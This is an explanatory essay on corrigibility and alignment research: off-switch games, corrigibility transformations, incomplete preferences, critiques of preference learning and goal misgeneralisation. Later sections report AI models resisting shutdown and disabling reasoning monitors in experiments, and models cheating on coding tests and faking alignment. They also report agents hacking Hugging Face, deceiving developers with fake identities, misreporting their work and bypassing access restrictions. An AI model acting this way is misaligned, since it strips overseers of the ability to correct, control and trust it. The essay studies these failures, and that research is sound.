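| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2, the pair does best when the assistant always asks and she approves only on version 2.0. They then earn 1 on average. If she can see the full number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, so she knows it has type B whenever it asks. She then refuses only on version 1.0, which avoids the −5, and they earn 4/3 on average. If the assistant still asked every time, they would earn only 7/6.

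Garber and colleagues also considered a user who draws no conclusions from being asked, which may be more realistic. Giving her more information could again make the assistant ask less, and could even leave her worse off. The assistant would then have a reason to prefer that she know less.

In these examples, the assistant bypasses the user because that is better for her on average, and she may well be happy with that. But a machine that bypasses her because it is better informed can look exactly like one that does so because it has learned the wrong values. If she wants the switch to protect her against the wrong values, she may prefer a machine that always asks, and accept an average of 7/6 instead of 4/3.

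### Ranking safety above the task

The obvious way to make a machine always ask is to reward asking directly, with a larger reward than any task could bring. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with five separate objectives, from most to least heavily weighted: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

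In the one-step version, the agent scores +1 on deference for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. For the freezer robot, the best and worst clear-outs differ by 100. If waiting and acting score the same on the three middle objectives, any deference weight above 50 makes the robot wait. It waits whether it is 70 or 99.9 per cent sure, and however unreliable its owner is. The weight stays the same when the human learns more, so the odd results of Garber and colleagues don't arise.

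A robot built this way no longer uses its own judgement about when to ask. It would wait for the toddler in the self-driving car, and it would ask before picking up every mug. Whether it avoids harm then depends on the person overseeing it. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that this design benefits people on average if they stop the agent whenever they expect harm and if shutting it down is not itself harmful.

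Nayebi also allows for objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. In the one-step case, the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the model error. The model error is the largest error across all possible histories, which is hard to check. Ordinary tests measure average error and could easily miss a rare situation in which the agent wrongly scored disobedience as deference. Further theorems cover agents that act over many steps and build other agents. But if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

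### Removing the gain from refusing

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) keeps the agent's original goal but changes how the agent scores its actions. Suppose a robot has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request in order to reach a target. A button off the route disables the requests. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse a request, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it waits near the tile for a request.

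Hudson starts by letting the robot refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to take a detour. The designers then score each action by what it would be worth if the robot refused, even when the robot accepts, and add a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the robot refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The robot therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks.

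The robot also has to be myopic. It gets its score when it chooses an action, and it maximizes only that score, so it has no later rewards to protect. It can still act sensibly over the long run because the score includes a prediction of the action's consequences.

The method's main advantage over an assistance game is that it works for nearly any goal, including a bad one. Hudson proves that it does not reduce the agent's performance before a request arrives, assuming that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. An extended version also discourages the agent from building incorrigible agents, but it needs a list of the actions that would create them.

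Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time with the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat in 92 per cent of cases, as expected, since the method makes a misbehaving model easier to stop without improving its goal. Because the goal was only in the prompt, the test measures how well models follow a description of corrigibility, not whether training would give them a corrigible goal.

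The method still has gaps. It doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests when it loses nothing by doing so. The agent can also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. And because it accepts any change that comes through the approved channel, whoever controls that channel can use the agent for their own ends.

### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The proofs use standard assumptions about rational choice, including that the agent can rank any two options. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption and giving the agent incomplete preferences.

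*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers a five-step history with two coins to a five-step history with one, but has no preference between any five-step history and any two-step history. Adding a coin to one of them doesn't make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent valued them equally. The agent therefore has no reason to give up anything for a longer history. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose randomly between the available lengths and to collect as many coins as they could within the chosen length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

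Thorstad objects to the loss in performance, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short game, or two if it first steps on a button that delays the end. An ordinary agent takes the two coins, while the trained agent picks each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the trained agent would average 50.5. It ignores the benefit of running longer, even when nobody has asked it to stop. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, so it can still fall short of corrigibility.

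Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also use incomplete preferences, but those of the human. Developers who collect ratings usually make people choose between two answers. Someone who can't compare them may choose one today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look unreliable to a machine designed to assume consistent preferences. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to someone who looks unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore let people say they can't compare the options.

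For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues add a strict "non-Archimedean" ranking, in which obeying a shutdown instruction counts for infinitely more than any task. Shutting down is better if the person has said "shut down", and carrying on is better if she hasn't. They admit that this would be hard to learn from preference data. So although they start from Russell's three principles and a machine that learns what people want, they impose the priority of shutdown as a rule.

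Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 against making a machine give infinite priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour, because it might use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### How hard is the problem?

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the shutdown problem to be hard enough to justify such drawbacks. He focuses on the case that matters most to people worried about extinction, in which a machine's actions would lead to catastrophe and people have asked it to stop.

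Thorstad disputes the common argument that almost any machine will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. He replies that machines may have many goals at once, which could include respecting human wishes, and that a catastrophe would set back many of the others. He also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog prefers eating something disgusting off the street to leaving it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running and still shut down when asked, either because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong or because it cares about doing what people ask.

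Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár make a different argument, based on how machines behave in situations unlike their training. They assume that a machine is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that fit equally well and favour staying on, so shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He says a machine that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never encountered one in training.

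Experiments have produced mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

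Thorstad takes this as a sign that the models needed clearer instructions. That explanation fits most of the results, but it fits less well with another finding from the same study, which Benavoli and colleagues mention. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence.

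Thorstad is right that the arguments need extra assumptions to reach catastrophe. But the obedient dog in his example has already learned to care about what its owner wants, while corrigibility researchers worry about a machine that hasn't. He also sets aside deception and manipulation, so his version of the problem leaves out a machine that hides the reasons people would have for shutting it down.

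### What would settle the dispute

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how often a value learner ends up wrong in a way that people's objections can't correct. Researchers could test this by training assistants like AssistanceZero with deliberate faults, such as a reversed sign, a missing goal or two actions under one label, and counting how many still stopped when told to. The people who design the assistants' uncertainty should not know which faults to expect. Carey's case for a separate module would be weaker if the assistants still stopped as they became more capable, and much stronger if they grew more confident and ignored the order.

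The freezer calculation depends on how often people err and how often a machine that is 99 per cent sure is wrong. Developers could measure both using assistants that always ask permission. Each time, the assistant would record what it would have done without permission, and the developers would later check whether it or the human had been right.

Tests of the alternative designs should include the same planted faults and a way around the switch, since that is where Carey's hard-coded shutdown failed. Researchers should also measure how much useful work each design loses when nothing is wrong. If a separate switch proved reliable and lost little useful work, designers could add it to an assistance game without first settling the dispute over value learning.

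Such tests would reveal less about the machines that worry Yudkowsky most, because a machine capable enough to recognise a test could obey the switch until it was able to refuse.

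## The view that preferences are the wrong target

Russell and the researchers who want a separate off switch mostly agree that a machine should learn a reward function that represents human preferences, but they disagree about what should happen when the machine gets that function wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, questions whether preferences are the right target. It groups four theses under the name preferentism and objects to each.

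| Thesis | Main objection |
| --- | --- |
| People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences | People have several values that they can't always put on one scale, and they build their preferences out of reasons |
| Maximising expected utility is the standard of rationality, for people and machines | A rational agent need not rank every pair of options, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are worth having |
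| Alignment with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences vary with context, change over time, and can be cruel or a product of oppression |
| Alignment with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | People's preferences have no agreed common scale, and no company able to build such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Most of their objections therefore don't apply to a kitchen robot choosing between coffee and tea. They worry about general assistants that help someone for years across many parts of life.

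Researchers rely heavily on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 79 per cent didn't define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation. The last figure is partly a result of how they chose the sample. They started from four much-cited papers on training models with human preferences and looked at work that cited them, and most such training maximises a learned reward by design. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 53 per cent on whether it described values in their social context.

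### Two options that no number can rank

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she has thought hard about it and doesn't prefer either. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether she values the two exactly equally. Suppose the new country then offers a £100 moving grant, and she still doesn't prefer either option. If she had valued them exactly equally before, she would now prefer to move, because moving with the grant is clearly better than moving without it.

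No assignment of one number to each option can represent this. Let U be the number:

- She doesn't prefer staying to moving, so U(stay) ≤ U(move).
- She doesn't prefer moving with the grant to staying, so U(move with grant) ≤ U(stay).
- She prefers moving with the grant to moving without it, so U(move) < U(move with grant).

Together these give U(move with grant) ≤ U(stay) ≤ U(move) < U(move with grant), which would make a number smaller than itself.

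Two scores per option, one for freedom and one for security, can easily represent her preferences. Staying scores (9, 2), moving scores (3, 8) and moving with the grant scores (3, 8.1). If she prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, then she prefers moving with the grant to moving without it, and can't rank either version of moving against staying.

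The example doesn't prove that her values are incommensurable, or without a common measure. She might have an exact ranking that she can't see clearly, and £100 would be too little to make it clear to her. In that case, she hesitates out of ignorance, which reward uncertainty is designed to handle. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that there is sometimes no right weighting to know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite economists' experiments as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

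### What a learner makes of forced choices

Suppose the woman has to choose every time, as raters usually do, and tosses a coin whenever she can't rank her options. She then chooses staying over either version of moving half the time, and always chooses the grant over no grant. A machine that fits the noisily rational model to a large and equal number of each choice gets the following results.

| Choice | What she does | What the best-fitting utilities predict |
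| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying over moving | 50% | 68% |
| Moving with the grant over staying | 50% | 68% |
| Moving with the grant over moving without it | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, and more data won't help, because the utilities the machine is meant to infer don't exist. Adjusting β won't help either, since that only rescales the utilities.

Benavoli and colleagues offer a more realistic account of the coin toss. They model a person with two utilities who, when forced to choose, weighs them slightly differently each time. Her choices vary only when the two utilities favor different options.

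This kind of wavering behaves differently from ordinary carelessness. In the noisily rational model, people become more consistent as the stakes rise, but in Benavoli and colleagues' model, multiplying both utilities by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the wavering is in the weighting. A machine using the noisily rational model could therefore watch someone agonise over which country to live in and conclude that she was careless or that little was at stake.

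### Not knowing which reward, and not knowing whether there is one

Russell's machine is uncertain about which reward function a person has. Spizzirri argues that assistance games can't represent uncertainty about whether she has one at all, because they assume she has a utility function.

Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to the woman caring only about freedom and caring only about security. Its average scores are 5.5 for staying, 5.5 for moving and 5.55 for moving with the grant. If it had to decide for her, it would send her abroad for the sake of £100. Asking her might not help, because she might reply "I can't say". If the machine treats that reply as equally likely from both kinds of person, the probabilities stay at 50 per cent and it still sends her abroad.

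Another machine could store the same two reward functions but treat both as hers. It would rank one option above another only if that option scored at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. It would rule out moving without the grant and leave her to choose between the other two options.

Designers could put the second machine into an assistance game. The hidden θ could stand for a set of reward functions, and the machine could give some probability to the set having only one member. It could use the small-improvement test as a question to learn whether this was the case. If £100 is enough for her to choose, the options were nearly tied. If she is still undecided at £1,000 and then £5,000, the gap is wide. Spizzirri's criticism is therefore right about the 2016 game but doesn't apply to every possible assistance game.

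Benavoli and colleagues have built a version of the off-switch game with several utilities. They prove that if the human is rational and can say that two options are incomparable, no alternative beats deferring to her. This is weaker than the original theorem, because when she can't rank the robot's proposal against leaving things as they are, acting at once isn't beaten either. In such cases they have the robot take no action, but that isn't neutral, since for the woman choosing a country it means staying.

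Spizzirri makes this point against all methods that keep several objectives separate. To act, the machine must choose, so it has to weigh the values after all, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking works well when the choice concerns one person's own life. It is much less practical for a system that moderates millions of posts, where free expression conflicts with users' safety and nobody has time to review every case.

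Keeping several utilities also takes a lot of computation. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) replaces them with a single rank. Options that no other option beats get rank 0, those unbeaten among the rest get rank 1, and so on. In the example, staying and moving with the grant both have rank 0, and moving without the grant has rank 1. This loses information, because staying now ranks above moving without the grant, although the woman doesn't prefer staying.

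### Is it irrational not to rank?

The main defence of utility functions is that others can exploit an agent who doesn't have one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires a person comparing any two options to prefer one or value them equally, which the woman doesn't do.

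The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. Suppose she has arranged to move with the grant. Someone offers to let her stay instead, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer moving. They then offer her the move without the grant, and she may accept that too. She has lost £100 through two trades, neither of which she had a reason to refuse.

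Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under that rule, she can still swap the move for staying, but she must then refuse the move without the grant. The drawback is that her choices now depend on her history, since someone who had been staying all along could accept the same offer. Gustafsson's argument assumes that rational choices don't depend on the past in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to doubt that assumption.

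Even if the money pump argument worked, it would show only that she ought to form a complete ranking. It wouldn't show that she already has one for a machine to discover, or how she should weigh security against freedom.

Coherence arguments are also of little use for predicting how machines will behave. Any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function, and many utility functions are too hard to maximise in practice. Designers may also have good reason to avoid giving a system a complete ranking of outcomes. Suppose an assistant scores 10 for each summary it writes and 6 for each proof it checks, and maximises its total over all the requests it receives. It has a reason to steer its user towards asking for summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it rank outcomes within a given sequence of requests but not across different sequences, much as Thornley's agents rank outcomes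 only when shutdown happens at the same time. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

### Preferences built out of reasons

Even a complete ranking of a person's preferences leaves out her reasons for them. The owner who always orders decaf may mean it when she asks for regular tonight. If the robot knew that she drinks decaf so she can sleep, and that she has a long drive tonight, it would bring her the regular.

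Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Health, honesty and beauty are thick concepts, which both describe and judge a thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The woman choosing a country can easily complete the first step, but she cannot fully weigh her values against each other in the second.

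A supporter of reward learning could reply that the robot only needs more features, such as whether the owner has to stay awake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this helps somewhat, but object that weighting features still assumes that values can always be traded off against each other. They add that some values take a lot of work to apply. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a machine has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. This second point is mostly about how to build a learner, since a reward function could include the result of that work.

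Russell answers by defining "preference" broadly. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum summary of *Human Compatible*, he uses the word as an economist would, to mean whatever a person would rather choose, which covers much more than comfort or pleasure. When people worry that his machines would take away human autonomy, Russell replies that people want to keep their autonomy, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. On this view, a machine that learns preferences will learn whatever structure they have.

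This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Russell's machine would care only about shallow wants, but a weaker answer to the problem of incommensurability. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks readers to imagine watching films of two possible future lives and saying which they prefer, or that they are indifferent, but the woman with the £100 grant would need an answer other than preference or indifference.

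Defining preferences broadly also makes them harder to learn. A reward that depends only on the present state can't easily represent keeping a promise, because that depends on what someone promised earlier. A utility function over whole histories can represent it, but if any such function is allowed, someone who buys ten apples and two oranges might like apples more, or might value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. The machine needs prior assumptions about people's reasons to rule out the second possibility.

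### What people would want on reflection

Another reply is that machines should satisfy what Gabriel calls informed preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. A superintelligent machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree.

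Idealising preferences handles plain mistakes well. If the woman wanted to move only because she had misread the visa rules, the machine would ignore that wish. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions, such as addiction, disqualify a choice. Preferences can't settle this, so the designers need a separate view of what is good for people.

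She might also know everything about both countries and still be unable to rank them. Yudkowsky's proposal handles this better than most, since a machine that acts only where wishes agree could leave the choice to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that it is far from clear how anyone would put such an abstract principle into practice.

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference for the shutdown problem, has also worked on combining a person's preferences into a utility function. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he describes human values as "contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined". He considers only the last really hard to deal with, because people mostly haven't considered the whole situation they face. He would respect both a person's preferences and her meta-preferences (preferences about her own preferences) as far as possible.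 Spizzirri replies that meta-preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way. If the woman can't rank freedom and security, she may have no settled view on how to rank them either.

### From what people do to what a machine ought to do

Spizzirri also raises a more general objection, based on David Hume's observation that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Everything a machine learns from behaviour is a fact about what people did. A person's choice might reflect a moral commitment, a whim, pressure from others, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the machine, and more records of choices won't show which of these should guide it. An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function and that the machine should maximise it, which Spizzirri considers a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice.

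Russell's first principle, which says what the machine should aim at, is certainly a moral commitment, but he makes it openly and doesn't claim to derive it from data. Any method needs a moral premise of this kind, and Spizzirri accepts that nothing can close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Russell still has to defend the principle on moral grounds, so the question is again whether preferences are the right thing to satisfy.

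Spizzirri argues more broadly that this gap combines with incommensurable values and changes in what value words mean to trap any system with a fixed specification. For example, designers might train an assistant to get users' consent, and define consent as explicit approval. If users later grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused, their explicit approval no longer guarantees free consent. Russell's machine would keep updating its beliefs about what people want, but only within the categories its designers gave it. Spizzirri wants systems that can revise those categories too, but admits that nobody knows whether such systems can be built and that their values might drift away from human ones unnoticed.

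### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each machine with the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would tell the woman choosing a country about the visa rules, her likely income and the risks of speaking freely, then leave the decision to her without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values change but would not manipulate them, and it would refuse to help her harm others.

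A good assistant also doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, so this account still includes reward uncertainty. The assistant would still learn the user's preferences, but as evidence of what the user values and within limits set by its role.

Companies already teach AI systems something like role standards. In RLHF, raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers misdescribe the method when they call it alignment with human preferences. But the usual reward model still combines these judgements into one number, so the problem of ranking returns when a request is useful to the user but risky for someone else, and the assistant has to weigh one standard against another.

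Some developers train models on a written list of principles, called a constitution, but writing the standards down doesn't remove the conflict. Spizzirri objects that telling a model to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict, and that training then settles it with a weighting hidden inside the network. Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. They want more structured "thick models of value", which would record how values support one another and how they apply in new situations, but say these are still mostly theoretical.

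Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, which can lead to a different result than counting preferences. In their example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, so a majority of raters would allow it. But a standard that each affected group could reasonably accept might give copyright holders a veto.

Where people can't agree, or can't negotiate every detail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people *would* agree to. This has the same weakness as idealised preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as a fair negotiation and predict how it would end. They acknowledge that fair agreement would need new political and economic institutions as well as better algorithms.

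## The view that training does not install the reward

Even if people could agree on the standards of a good assistant, developers would still have to get those standards into a machine, just as they would a reward function or uncertainty about one. An assistance game skips this step by defining the robot's payoff as the human's reward. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and no line of their code specifies a goal. Developers choose a training process and then study the system it produces.

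Some researchers therefore think that arguing over which reward to give a machine overlooks the harder problem of getting a network to aim at the reward it is scored on. If training doesn't reliably do that, the off-switch theorem describes a kind of machine that nobody yet knows how to make.

### What a reward does to a network

In one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the training program updates the network after each action:

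new weights = old weights + α × R × g

Here R is the reward, α is a small constant, and g is the change in the weights that makes the action just taken more likely.

Suppose the kitchen robot has a single weight, w. It heats the water with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)) and otherwise pours it cold. The weight starts at 0, so the robot heats the water half the time. On one try it heats the water and gets a reward of 10. For this action g is 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of heating rises to 62 per cent. A reward of 20 would have raised the probability to 73 per cent.

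The reward only set the size of the step. The robot is now more likely to heat water, but nothing in it represents the number 10 or the owner's enjoyment of her tea. A large network contains much more that an update can strengthen, such as the ability to recognise the kettle or predict what the owner will do next. The network could come to aim at hot water, at a pleased owner, at the click of the kettle or at the reward itself. If these aims lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward.

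On this view, a reward shapes a network but doesn't describe what the network wants. Similarly, someone who knows that heroin would feel very rewarding can still refuse it because it would ruin things they already care about.

Training keeps whatever scores highest, but it need not produce a network whose goal is a high score, because it favours everything that goes along with a high score just as strongly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

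This argument shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't rule it out. A network can learn to plan, and it could plan for reward. Language models also learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about scoring well that training could strengthen. So far there is little sign of models seeking reward for its own sake. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model on increasingly blatant ways of gaming its tasks and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward code, which it almost never did. Models do often cheat on coding tasks by writing in the expected answers, but a model can do that without seeking reward for its own sake.

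If this view is right, wireheading is less likely, which is good news for Russell's programme. But even a correct reward might not become the machine's goal.

### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right training signal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a network that behaves well for the right reasons. King Midas and the content feed are outer failures because the objective was wrong. An inner failure can happen even when the reward is exactly right.

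Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, treats outer and inner alignment as problems of checking. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, when the overseers can't tell whether a complicated piece of work is good. Inner alignment means making sure that a model that behaves well where people can check also behaves well where they can't.

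### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of an inner failure comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

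The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent does badly in a new setting because it still acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. Such an agent can do far more damage than one that has lost its skills.

In a second game, the researchers tested what agents learn when two visual clues coincide. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

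An agent may have more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the component of their agents that chose actions had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the component that estimated future reward.

The CoinRun levels couldn't show whether the coin or the far wall mattered, just as Alice's maps couldn't show what she thought of lava. With inverse reward design, her robot allowed for both possibilities. The CoinRun agent had no way to do this, and it learned a behaviour that worked on those levels.

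The problem in CoinRun was fairly easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that went on learning in the changed levels also went for the coin, although it received no information about rewards there. But these researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level. The developers of a general assistant would have to guess which of the many regularities in its training the assistant had learned in place of the intended goal.

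### Current versions of the argument

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes two things developers might want. Goal alignment means a system tries to accomplish the goal it has been set, which includes working out what people mean by their instructions. Value alignment means it holds high-level principles and acts reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or its situation is unfamiliar.

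"Value alignment" here refers to a property of the model, whereas Russell used the phrase for the whole problem of serving human values. An assistance game also blurs Pachocki's distinction, because its robot must infer what people value to know its goal. Pachocki admits the distinction is blurry for this reason.

Pachocki describes two main methods of alignment training, each with a weakness. Developers can reward actions that fit a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but depends on the model generalising to situations the training didn't cover. Developers can also build on the good behaviour a model has learned from its training text. Enough later training on very hard objectives can erode this behaviour, because the model learns to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to favour whatever achieves the objective.

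Hubinger is more cheerful about the present, and in late 2025 thought most current models fairly well aligned. His worry is about later ones. At the start of 2024 he had put numbers on three ways in which inner alignment could fail catastrophically:

- Learning to predict text could by itself produce a misaligned model. He gave this 5 to 10 per cent, and has since lowered it to between 1 and 5, because larger models have continued to behave as predictors.
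- Reinforcement learning could strengthen a misaligned persona, one of the characters that a language model has learned to imitate. He gave this 10 to 15 per cent. The bad personas seen so far are easy to catch, since they often write down their bad reasons, but he expects more capable models to hide them better.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could produce agents with long-term goals of their own. He gave this 20 to 25 per cent.

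The last one worries him most. Gathering money and influence helps an agent run a company well, whatever the company is for. An agent that had acquired the wrong long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in training, so that nobody changed it. That behaviour would earn full reward, so training would not correct the goal.

In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader objected that hiding a goal uses limited computation, which training should tend to redirect to the task. Another expected developers to learn from their failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Both replies are reasonable for the models Hubinger had seen, but the second depends on people noticing the failure and still being able to fix it.

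### What trained models have done

In his essay, Hubinger reports that Anthropic had seen a model become badly misaligned after learning to cheat in the kind of environments the company uses to train its products. The cheating was narrow, but the misalignment spread to other behaviour, including pretending to be aligned. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. This is good evidence that a reward doesn't determine a goal, because the model can earn the same reward for the same cheating with or without the prompt, yet behave differently in other situations.

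OpenAI's agents generalised only part of their training in 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, they kept to the boundary against manipulating people into giving them access, but crossed others by acting outside their task and against the spirit of values they had been taught in other settings.

Pachocki also wrote in early September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the institute's account of the model creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but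 it also attacked targets it had described as real. Both assessments can be true, because a model can improve on average and get worse in a particular kind of situation.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, was due for release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected a major improvement in how well it worked without human help. But in OpenAI's own tests, it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope and at truthfully reporting what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) attributes these results to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. This combination is bad for deference, because a person can't correct an action that the machine has misreported. OpenAI dropped the release but will build later versions on the same base model.

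Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own web tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) adds that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

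In Russell's model, a restriction is a human action and therefore evidence of what people want. An owner who requires a token to enter a site doesn't want everyone inside. A machine that was learning what people want would take that into account, along with the wishes of the user who sent it there. Claude seems to have treated such restrictions as obstacles to finishing the task.

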